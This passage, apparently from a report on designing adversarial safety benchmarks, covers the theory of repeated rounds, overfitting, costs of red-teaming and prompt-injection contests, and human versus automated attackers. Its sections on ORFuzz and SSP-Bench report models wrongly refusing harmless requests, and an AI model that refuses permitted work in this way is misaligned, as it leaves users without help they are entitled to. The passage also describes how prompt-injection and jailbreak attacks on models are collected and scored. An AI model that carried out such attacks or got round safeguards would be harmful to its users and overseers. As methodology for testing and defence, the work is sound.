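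A narrow safety policy may be more like the ten paragraphs. If developers train models on many rounds about one well-defined harm, the models may really improve at handling it, and a better score on the next such round would be believable. Neither study gives evidence that the improvement would extend to harms the rounds left out, so a refresh should introduce new subject matter as well as new wording. The hate-speech rounds on Dynabench are consistent with this, since models came to do about as well on the next round as on the last one they had trained on, until the annotators began using emoji.

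### How far repeated rounds can go in theory

In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) asked how much repeated rounds can improve a classifier in principle. They start with a target population of every input that matters and a dataset that may represent it imperfectly. They assume that developers, given any dataset, produce a classifier whose error rate on it is within ε of the best possible. The main version of the theory also assumes that a perfect classifier exists, so each classifier's error rate on its own training data is at most ε.

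A round has three steps:

1. Developers train a classifier on the current dataset.
2. Annotators find the inputs in the target population that this classifier gets wrong, and sample evenly from them.
3. Organisers create the next dataset by mixing the starting data and the errors from every round so far, in equal parts.

The final product is not the latest classifier but a majority vote of all of them.

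If ε = 5% and the starting data match the target population, the first classifier is right 95% of the time. The 5% it gets wrong could contain the cases that matter most, so the theoretical question is whether more rounds can push the error rate well below ε.

If developers were perfect, they would never repeat a mistake that annotators had added to the dataset. No two classifiers would then fail on the same input, and a vote of three would always be right. Imperfect developers repeat some mistakes, but the mixing limits how many. Suppose that the starting data match the target population:

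- The first classifier fails on at most ε of all inputs.
- The second trains on a dataset made up half of starting data and half of the first classifier's mistakes. An error rate of ε on the whole means at most 2ε on either half. Both classifiers therefore fail together on at most 2ε × ε = 2ε² of all inputs.
- The third trains on three equal parts and fails on at most 3ε of each. It shares at most 3ε × ε = 3ε² with the first classifier and 3ε × 2ε = 6ε² with the second.

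The vote is wrong only when at least two of the three classifiers are wrong, so its error rate is at most 2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε². With ε = 5%, this bound is 2.75%, a little over half of the original error rate.

Shirali and colleagues state this result as O(ε²), which omits the constant 11. The bound also depends on how well the starting data represent the target population. They measure the mismatch, d, as the largest difference between any two classifiers' rate of disagreement on the starting data and their rate of disagreement in the population. This adds 8εd to the bound. If d is also 5%, the guarantee weakens to 4.75%, hardly better than where the developers started.

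More rounds may not help. Shirali and colleagues also proved that, for any number of rounds from three up, the vote can still have an error rate of at least ε²/8. They constructed classifiers that all fail on the same small group of inputs and otherwise make different mistakes. With ε = 5%, each classifier fails on 1.25% of inputs, and all of them fail on the same 0.03%. The annotators report this group every time, but it makes up only 2.5% of each classifier's mistakes, so developers can keep ignoring it and still meet their 5% standard.

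This is a worst case, and the proof doesn't show that a typical series will behave this way. The upper and lower limits match only in that both shrink with the square of ε. At ε = 5%, they are 2.75% and 0.03%, so rounds after the third could still help a lot. The theory does rule out a general guarantee that later rounds will bring the error rate below order ε².

**A layered design has a better guarantee, but only when models are already accurate.** Organisers first run three rounds and combine the classifiers into a vote. They then add that vote's mistakes to the starting data, run three more rounds, and do the same again. The final answer is a vote of the three votes. This takes nine rounds of annotation and reduces the guaranteed error rate to order ε³. Shirali and colleagues proved that the second layer isn't guaranteed to square the error again, which would give ε⁴.

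The constants in their proofs make a large difference in practice. The figures below assume that the starting data match the target population.

| | Formula | ε = 5% | ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible error rate after three rounds | 11ε² | 2.75% | 0.11% |
| Error rate that can remain after any number of rounds | ε²/8 | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| Highest possible error rate with the layered design | 543ε³ | 6.8% | 0.05% |
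| Error rate that can remain with the layered design | ε³/2 | 0.006% | 0.00005% |

At ε = 5%, the layered guarantee is worse than the 5% that developers could reach without any rounds. It beats the guarantee for three simple rounds only when ε is below about 2%. More careful proofs might produce smaller constants, but the ε³ result alone doesn't justify paying for nine rounds.

**Randomly labelled inputs can build up in the dataset.** Suppose the share of inputs with random labels is larger than ε. No classifier can predict those labels, so the same inputs keep coming back as errors. Shirali and colleagues proved that these inputs can come to make up a substantial part of the dataset. In the earlier example, 10% of inputs had arbitrary labels and accounted for 50 of the model's 70 apparent errors. If organisers mix all 70 errors with the starting data, giving each set equal weight, the share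 of arbitrary labels rises from 10% to 41% after a single round.

The theory leaves out validators, who would remove some of these inputs, so the result is best read as an argument for validation. It applies to testing too, because a test set that filled with such errors would increasingly measure how well models guess arbitrary labels.

### Simulated rounds without annotators

Shirali and colleagues also simulated the simple loop on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and on 50,000 sentence pairs from the inference dataset SNLI. They trained a small network on each dataset and kept only the examples it classified correctly, so that zero error was achievable. They then trained new networks round after round, each time giving more weight to examples that earlier networks had got wrong. A program identified the mistakes, so the simulation involved no annotator fatigue or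 disputed labels.

They repeated this 100 times on the images and 50 times on the sentences. The average error rate of the vote never reached zero, even after 20 or more rounds. This suggests that the problem in the proof isn't confined to artificial cases, although the networks were tiny by current standards.

The simulations also suggest a measure that organisers could monitor. In the image runs, the vote's error rate in round 4 was only weakly correlated with its error rate in round 25 (0.18). A better predictor was the extent to which the networks' shared mistakes fell on inputs that the vote also got wrong (0.46). In the sentence runs, the same measure in round 6 had a correlation of 0.68 with the final error rate. Organisers of a safety project could keep a list of items that every successive model has failed. If that list stops shrinking while the fooling rate keeps falling, the models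 are probably fixing new mistakes but keeping an old weakness.

### What the theory leaves out

The theory is about whether rounds lead to better classifiers, not whether scores on those rounds are valid. It includes no test set that developers could overfit to. It also assumes that annotators can find every kind of mistake, while real annotators tend to exploit the few they discover first. Shirali and colleagues point out that these generous assumptions make their negative results more worrying. The assumptions also limit how well the positive results can guide practice.

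Most projects also deploy the latest model instead of a vote, and the theoretical guarantee is much weaker for a single model. On starting data, the third classifier's error rate can be up to 3ε, or 15% when ε is 5%, and the tenth's can be up to 50%. Each new round reduces the starting data's share of the mix, so a model can meet the developers' target while doing worse on ordinary inputs. Keeping the share of ordinary data fixed would be a simple precaution.

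### Do adversarial rounds neglect ordinary cases?

Bowman and Dahl similarly argue that a benchmark should cover the full range of skills a task requires, so that a clearly higher score is strong evidence of a better model. A test built from one model's failures leaves out whatever that model already does well, even if it is important.

The question-answering study shows this happening. In matching sets of 1,130 questions, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when" and 220 with "who", compared with 50 and 159 of those that fooled BERT. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT was good at questions about dates and people, so workers learned to avoid them. In a safety round, annotators would presumably stop writing open threats once the target model reliably caught them. A later model could then lose the ability to catch them without its score changing.

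Bowman and Dahl also warn that such a test can reward a model for making different mistakes, even if it makes just as many. Suppose two filters each fail on 10% of inputs and their mistakes are unrelated. On a test made only of the first filter's failures, the first scores 0% and the second about 90%. A developer could gain an advantage just by making its model's mistakes unlike those of the target model.

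There are several replies to these objections, and they address different parts of the problem.

Kiela and colleagues say that the worst case is more interesting than the average case for systems that people rely on in critical settings. This is a good reason to run adversarial rounds for safety, where a few failures can matter more than thousands of correct answers. It doesn't justify dropping ordinary cases, and Kiela and colleagues recommend testing on both.

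The 20-round study offers some evidence against the claim that adversarial writing makes data narrower. In samples of equal size, data from the updated loop contained 25,600 different word pairs, compared with 23,300 for ordinary data, and its sentences were less similar to one another. It also contained fewer accidental clues to the label. A model given the written sentence without the paragraph predicted the label correctly 69.7% of the time, compared with 75.4% for ordinary data.

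This is only a partial answer, because the researchers kept every validated sentence, including those that had not fooled the model, whereas Bowman and Dahl are most concerned about sets that contain only failures. A varied vocabulary also doesn't guarantee that a safety test covers every harm. For example, a set of a thousand differently worded veiled insults would score well on measures like these but include no open threats.

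Bowman and Dahl would prefer larger and better ordinary benchmarks, but by their own figures, these need far more items as models improve. A few thousand items are enough to detect an improvement in accuracy from 80% to 81%. Detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1%, which removes the same proportion of errors, takes about a hundred times as many. Adversarial items are attractive for safety tests partly because they concentrate effort on rare failures.

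Bowman and Dahl suggest frequent tests on an ordinary benchmark, along with occasional contests that compare how hard it is to find valid failures in each of several systems. This combination seems sensible for safety testing too. Adversarial rounds are a useful addition to tests of ordinary cases, though a poor substitute for them, and are especially useful if organisers also keep validated attempts that didn't fool the model.

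### Recent comparisons on safety tests

Comparing a model's scores on old and new items can reveal overfitting, but three recent studies of safety tests show that the results can be hard to interpret.

Young found that guardrail models scored between 6.5 and 57.2 points lower on new prompts than on public ones. But the new prompts disguised the aim of the request with a plausible professional reason, as when a vendor asks how to get into a company's database. A smaller share of them were also harmless. Young's totals imply that about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guardrail that let everything through would therefore have scored 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, a drop of 31 points without any overfitting.

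This difference probably explains most of the drop for Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B, which passed 97.3% of harmless prompts but caught only 21.8% of harmful ones. Even if it had caught the same share of harmful prompts in both groups, its score would have fallen by about 24 points, and it actually fell by 26. But the mix of harmful and harmless prompts explains almost none of the 57-point drop for Qwen3Guard-8B, which handled both kinds of public prompts about equally well. Its detection rate on harmful prompts must have fallen from about 91% to about 30%. Young's data can't separate the effect of new wording on this drop from that of greater difficulty.

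Difficulty clearly matters, because error rates varied greatly among the public prompts. Across all the guardrails, the error rate was between 9% and 28% for the categories of JailbreakBench, but 57% for a collection of real jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023. Those jailbreaks had been public for years, and the guardrails still let about 46% of them through.

*SSP-Bench* (2026) compares fixed safety tests with a benchmark that generates new prompts automatically. Models' average results on the fixed refusal tests correlated at 0.73 with their results on the generated prompts. Individual tests had lower correlations, at 0.68 for WildGuard, 0.31 for Anthropic Red Team and −0.06 for LlamaGuard-1. An evaluator should therefore draw old items from several tests.

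A correlation shows whether two tests put models in a similar order, not whether scores have dropped. If every model lost 20 points on the new prompts, the correlation could still be perfect. A low correlation doesn't prove overfitting, since it can also occur when nearly all models pass an old test and their scores differ only by chance.

*ORFuzz* (2025) instead collects new harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. A program generated the requests, and its developers kept 1,855 that at least three of five target models had refused. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B refused 70.9% of them. This figure shows that the requests exploit a weakness many models share, but it doesn't measure how often the model refuses new harmless requests in general. Measuring that would also require requests that were not selected for causing refusals.

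### A test with three kinds of items

An evaluator can separate these effects by scoring each model on three sets:

- **Old public items** from published safety tests.
- **Fresh untargeted items**, which people write to match the old ones without seeing any model's responses.
- **Fresh targeted items**, which people write to fool a model.

A drop in a model's score from old items to fresh untargeted ones suggests overfitting if the two sets are equally hard. The further drop on targeted items shows how much worse the model does when someone is looking for weaknesses. The targeted items should be written against a model outside the comparison, because selecting items that a model fails would put that model at a disadvantage.

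Testing a reference model that finished training before the old tests came out can again show whether the old and untargeted items are equally hard. The table gives invented results for harmful prompts.

| Model | Old public items | Fresh untargeted items | Fresh targeted items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 76 | 75 | 56 |
| Model P | 94 | 93 | 85 |
| Model Q | 94 | 80 | 71 |
| Model R | 94 | 92 | 58 |

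The reference model loses only one point on the untargeted items, so these items are about as hard as the old ones. Model Q loses 14 points on them, so it has probably overfitted. Model R shows little sign of overfitting but does badly against people who are trying to fool a model. Without the middle column, the evaluator would see a drop of 23 points for Q and 36 for R, and might wrongly conclude that R had overfitted more. Model P does well on all three sets.

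For the comparison to work, the two fresh sets must differ only in their targeting. Evaluators can randomly assign which writers see a model's responses, as Kaushik and colleagues did. Both groups should have the same topics, guidelines and time, and write the same proportion of harmless items as the old tests contain. Validators should check items from both groups in random order, under the same rule. Evaluators should then run every model on all three sets in the same period and with the same grader.

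With 500 items in each set, the standard error of a drop like Q's is about 2 points, so a 14-point drop is clearly real, but a 3-point drop could be chance.

Rewording the old items can help show which kind of overfitting caused a large drop on untargeted items. If Q's score falls to about 80 when only the wording changes, Q has probably memorised the original text. If the score stays near 94, Q has more likely learned the topics and tricks of the old tests. Repeatedly scoring versions of the model on the old tests can produce either pattern, so the evaluator should also ask how many versions the developer tried on them.

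Harmless requests need their own three sets and a separate table. In *SSP-Bench*, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models scored 98% to 99% for safety on freshly generated prompts but answered only 78% to 84% of harmless borderline questions.

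## Budgeting a refresh and deciding when to run one

An adversarial round usually becomes more expensive as the target model improves, because annotators make more failed attempts for each success. Organisers therefore can't budget for a series by multiplying the price of its first round. For a test made only of confirmed failures, they can estimate the cost of each accepted item:

cost per accepted item = (w + h) / (f × v) + c / v + F / n

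- w is the annotator's pay for one attempt, including any welfare support that grows with working time.
- h is the cost of running the target model for one attempt.
- f is the fooling rate.
- v is the share of apparent failures that validators confirm.
- c is the cost of checking one apparent failure, including expert review of disputed cases.
- F is the fixed cost of the round, such as recruitment, training and counselling.
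- n is the number of accepted items.

The first term can grow quickly, as the dialogue-safety rounds of Dinan and colleagues show. The table combines their fooling rates with invented prices: $0.70 per attempt, $0.75 per check, and $3,000 in fixed costs for 1,000 accepted items. It assumes that validators confirm 60% of apparent failures.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | With dialogue context |
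|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling rate | 74.3% | 31.1% | 18.3% | 76.8% |
| Attempts per success | 1.3 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 1.3 |
| Cost of attempts per accepted item | $1.57 | $3.75 | $6.38 | $1.52 |
| Cost of checking | $1.25 | $1.25 | $1.25 | $1.25 |
| Fixed costs | $3.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Total | $5.82 | $8.00 | $10.63 | $5.77 |

The cost of attempts quadruples between rounds 1 and 3, but the total rises by only 83%, because the estimate assumes the other costs stay the same, which may not hold in practice. Validators confirmed only about 49% of apparent failures in the later rounds of Adversarial NLI, and at that rate an item in round 3 would cost $12.34. Annotators may also need longer for each attempt. Kiela and colleagues note that the time per valid example in *Beat the AI* rose as the target models became stronger.

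### What rounds have cost

The best-known prices are old and come from datasets of short sentences written by crowdworkers, mostly for training. In 2021 Kiela and colleagues reported, based on figures from the datasets' creators, that each validated example cost about $0.50 in SNLI, $0.64 in MultiNLI and $1.00 in Adversarial NLI, the only one of the three that involved fooling a model. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, the 20-round study, also put the cost of an adversarial example at roughly twice that of an ordinary one.

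Kiela and colleagues suggest that adversarial datasets could be a bargain despite their extra cost if they stay useful for longer. An item that costs twice as much would have to last more than twice as long to save money, and there is little evidence on whether adversarial items do.

Expert attacks on current models cost far more. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of a defence against prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads), seven experienced red-teamers worked for 144 hours at a total cost of about $20,000. Public contests look much cheaper. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest with 464 participants and $40,000 in prizes. Gray Swan AI ran that contest and the 2025 agent contest, which is also in the table.

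| | Money spent | Attempts | Successes | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven experts | About $20,000 | 2,894 | 386 | $6.91 | $52 |
| Dziemian and colleagues | $40,000 in prizes | 271,588 | 8,648 | $0.15 | $4.63 |
| 2025 agent contest | $171,800 in prizes | About 1.8 million | About 62,000 | $0.10 | $2.77 |

The contest figures leave out staff, software, model hosting and scenario design. They also count many attacks that a test wouldn't use. Dziemian and colleagues kept at most nine attacks per combination of model and scenario, which left 2,679 attacks at $15 in prizes each. The same calculation for the 4,700 attacks in the 2025 benchmark gives $37. Both figures are still lower than the experts' $52, but the gap is much smaller than the cost per success suggests.

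Advertised pay varies widely. Mercor's *AI Safety Red Teamer*, an undated job advert, offers $70 to $84 an hour. In July 2026 the job marketplace OpenTrain advertised $20 to $22 an hour for red-teamers who speak Bangla or Odia, and up to $100 for someone to lead quality checks. Adverts are weak evidence of what people earn, but they show that a single hourly rate isn't enough to budget a multilingual test.

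A bounty suits a failure so serious that a single case matters, but it won't produce enough items for a test set. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards to $50,000, which would buy nearly 1,000 ordinary successful attacks at the experts' price.

### How many items a round needs

The number of items depends on how precise the result has to be. For an error rate p and a margin of error d, at 95% confidence, the usual formula is:

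n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

The fooling rate in the last of the four hate-speech rounds was 27.7%. Estimating such a rate to within 3 percentage points takes 855 independent items, and estimating it to within 1 point takes about 7,700. To measure a change between two rounds to within 3 points, organisers need about 1,710 items in each. These figures count all valid attempts, including those that didn't fool the model. At a rate of 27.7%, only about 237 of 855 attempts would fool it.

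Items by the same annotator aren't independent, since some people are better at fooling models and most reuse their tricks. Survey statisticians correct for this by multiplying the required number of items by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per annotator and ρ is the correlation between two items by the same person. ρ is about 0.01 if annotators' underlying fooling rates have a standard deviation of 4.5 points, and about 0.05 if the standard deviation is 10 points.

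This table shows the total number of items needed to estimate a rate of 27.7% to within 3 points, if all annotators write equally many:

| Annotators | Standard deviation of 4.5 points | Standard deviation of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,840 | Impossible |
| 20 | 1,480 | Impossible |
| 50 | 1,020 | 5,600 |
| 100 | 930 | 1,420 |

"Impossible" means that no number of items would be enough. With 20 annotators whose fooling rates vary by 10 points, the margin of error can't fall below 4.4 points, because the result depends on which 20 people the organisers hired. Once a team has written about a thousand items, hiring more people usually improves precision more than having the same people write more items.

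Unequal contributions make the problem worse. Dziemian and colleagues report that a small number of skilled participants disproportionately influenced their results, so even 464 participants may provide less independent evidence than one would expect from that many people. Organisers can estimate ρ from a pilot or an earlier round if they recorded who wrote each item.

### Helping annotators find failures

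Organisers can reduce costs by giving annotators something to start from. Goldzycher and colleagues tried three forms of support while building GAHD, their German hate-speech dataset of 10,996 examples. After a first round of free writing, each round used a different method:

- **Round 2:** Annotators checked machine translations of entries from the English hate-speech rounds that the target model had misclassified. They could also write new entries inspired by them.
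- **Round 3:** The target model classified a million sentences from German newspapers and flagged 8,056 as hateful. Since newspapers rarely print hate speech, most of these were probably false alarms, and annotators checked 3,227 of them.
- **Round 4:** Annotators wrote perturbations (minimal edits) of difficult examples from earlier rounds.

To compare the rounds as training data, the researchers added 800 examples from each to the original training set and measured accuracy on the German version of HateCheck. Accuracy was 76.8% before the additions.

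| | Examples collected | Share hateful | Change in accuracy from 800 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, free writing | 2,175 | 46.0% | +2.8 points |
| Round 2, translations | 4,134 | 73.6% | +1.2 points |
| Round 3, newspaper sentences | 3,227 | 1.5% | −2.1 points |
| Round 4, edits | 1,460 | 39.4% | +1.3 points |
| Mixture of all four | | | +9.8 points |

The mixture did far better than any single round. This may be partly because round 2 was mostly hateful and round 3 was almost entirely harmless. But rounds 1 and 4 were fairly balanced and still helped much less than the mixture, so variety seems to matter too. Using all 7,701 training examples raised accuracy by 12.2 points, so 800 mixed examples provided about four-fifths of the benefit with a tenth of the data.

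Goldzycher and colleagues conclude that support made the work more efficient, but they don't report how long each round took. The efficiency gains came mainly from rounds 2 and 3, where annotators mostly checked texts that had already fooled the model. Annotators didn't fool the model more often with support. They succeeded with 41.3% of their entries in round 1, compared with 34.5% of the new entries in round 2 and 37.8% of the edits in round 4. The target model had improved by then, so these rates don't show that support made annotators worse.

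The newspaper method looks the most useful of the three for a test set. It finds real sentences that a filter wrongly blocks, and organisers pay only for checking. The translations are less suitable because the English originals were already public, so a multilingual model may have trained on them. Edits of published examples have a similar problem.

An assistant model can also suggest inputs. *Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) tested this in question answering, again to collect training data. Annotators read a passage, chose an answer and could ask for a suggested question, which they could accept, edit or ignore. In some versions, the assistant also suggested the answer.

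When annotators tried to fool the target without an assistant, the validated model error rate was 1.86% and each confirmed failure took 4,863 seconds. The fastest setting used an assistant, trained on earlier adversarial questions, that suggested answers and the questions the target handled worst. The error rate rose to 9.46%, and the time per confirmed failure fell to 668 seconds. At $20 an hour, this would cut the labour cost of writing from about $27 to $3.70 per confirmed failure.

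Models trained on data from the fastest setting did better on the two hardest adversarial test sets than models trained on unassisted adversarial data, but they did worse on a group of outside datasets. There, the unassisted data gave an average F1 of 58.8, higher than any assisted setting, compared with 55.2 for the fastest setting.

In a safety test, an assistant trained on past rounds would tend to suggest tricks from those rounds, which developers may already have trained against. It would be safer to have annotators write some items without help, for comparison. If assisted items are much easier than unassisted ones for models trained on earlier rounds, the assistant is probably repeating old ideas.

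### Human and machine attackers

Automated tools can now write whole attacks, and their success rate is often higher than people's. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analysed attempts at Crucible's AI security challenges. Users solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried with automated approaches, compared with 47.6% of those they tried manually. However, users chose their own approach, and the small share who automated anything (3% to 5%) may simply have been more skilled.

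OpenAI made a more direct comparison in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). They trained a model, also called GPT-Red, to find prompt injections and tested it against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe. An ordinary GPT-5.5 that wrote a single attack without access to the target did about as well as the human participants. It did better with access to the target, and GPT-Red did best.

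The comparison favours machines in some respects. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that contest participants range from experts to beginners, so their average understates what a skilled person can do. It also warns against comparing numbers of attempts, because automated attempts are much easier to make. Even so, GPT-Red's lead was large, and a machine is probably the better choice for organisers who only want more successful attacks on a known scenario.

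The evidence on variety is less clear. When Wallace and colleagues trained early attackers against a single target, the attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many targets led them to search for each one's particular weaknesses. But people designed the contest's scenarios and goals, and Wallace and colleagues note that humans may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) similarly describes manual red teaming as critical for finding new forms of attack. None of these studies compares how many distinct ideas people and machines find for the same money, which is what a test organiser most needs to know.

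Building a strong attacker also takes a lot of computing. Training GPT-Red took about as much as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Because OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, new attacks from GPT-Red would be a poor independent test of GPT-5.6.

It makes sense to pay people to invent new scenarios, harms and tricks, then use machines to produce variations. People should check the variations. Organisers should report human-written and machine-written items separately and limit the number of variations per idea, since 100 versions of one trick add little to a test's coverage.

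### When to run a round

Rounds can be frequent if organisers have a platform and a pool of annotators ready. The 20-round study finished each round in about 24 hours, although it collected only 550 short examples per method. Dziemian and colleagues planned to hold their contest quarterly. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, the contest ran six times between late 2025 and August 2026, including once a month from June to August.

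A calendar is useful for planning, but a round is most valuable when something has changed. Good reasons to run one include:

- The developer is about to release a new model or has changed its filters substantially.
- The system accepts a new kind of input or can take new actions.
- A new harm has appeared, or people have found a new way to express an old one.
- Test items have leaked, or a developer has trained on them.
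- Models do clearly better on the old items than on fresh untargeted ones of equal difficulty.
- Nearly every current model passes the existing test.

A new round is worth running when the kind of input changes, even if the last round found few failures, as the dialogue-safety rounds showed when annotators began replying to conversations.

If organisers are unsure whether to run a full round, they can start with a pilot. With 200 independent attempts, they can estimate a fooling rate near 28% to within about 6 points, which is precise enough to show whether a full round would cost roughly as much as the last one or several times more.

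### Why the fooling rate has fallen

In the 20-round study, one group of annotators attacked a model that was updated between rounds, while another attacked a model that never changed. The fooling rate fell for the first group but stayed roughly constant for the second, so the likely cause of the drop was the model updates rather than annotator fatigue.

Dziemian and colleagues found a similar pattern in their contest, where successful attacks on each unchanged model accumulated at a nearly constant rate. But both projects drew on more than 100 people, and a team of ten writing hateful messages for months could tire much sooner.

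Organisers with a small team can send some attempts to an old, unchanged model and read the two rates together:

| Fooling rate on the old model | Fooling rate on the current model | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Falling | The current model is stronger | Continue, or try a new kind of input |
| Falling | Falling by a similar amount | The annotators have become less effective | Offer breaks, bring in new people or change the topic |
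| Rising | Steady | Both the annotators and the model have improved | Continue |
| Falling | Steady | The annotators are less effective and the current model is weaker | Check for a regression in the model |

The comparison works only if the rules for success, the number of tries and the validation stay the same. A stricter validator would lower both validated error rates, which would look like fatigue. Annotators may also do worse against the old model without being tired, because they have stopped using tricks that work on it but not on the new one. A few interviews with annotators would help to distinguish fatigue from these other causes.

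### Publishing, retiring and stopping

Organisers have to publish enough for others to judge the test without giving away its items. Dziemian and colleagues released their evaluation software but held back most of the attacks. They published 95 that worked on Alibaba's Qwen model but on none of the closed models. Each participating lab received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, while the British and American government AI institutes received everything.

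Sharing attacks with a developer helps it fix real weaknesses, but the shared attacks are then no longer a clean test of its later models. Organisers can hold back a random half to check whether the fix worked, though not to test how the model handles new kinds of attack.

For most safety tests, organisers should publish the guidelines, the validation rule, the number of attempts, the results by type of harm and a few sample items. They can release the remaining items once a new round has replaced them, unless those items would help people do serious harm.

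A round should stop counting towards the main score once its items have leaked, a developer has trained on them, or nearly every model passes them. It should also stop counting if a policy change has made many of its labels wrong and nobody has corrected them. However, organisers should keep running correctly labelled old rounds to check whether old weaknesses have returned. Kiela and colleagues compare this to software testing, where writing new tests doesn't mean throwing away the old ones.

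Deciding when to end a whole series is harder. The 20-round study stopped when accuracy on its validation data began to level off, which is a reasonable rule for collecting training data. For a test, it makes more sense to track how many new kinds of failure each round reveals. If a round costs more than the last and reveals only variations on known tricks, the organisers should change the topic, the kind of input or the annotators before paying for another. If the changed round reveals nothing new either, they can pause the series until one of the triggers occurs.

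A round that finds no failures still has a margin of error. If 300 independent attempts produce no failures, the true failure rate for the same attackers and task could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who can make thousands of attempts would probably find a failure.
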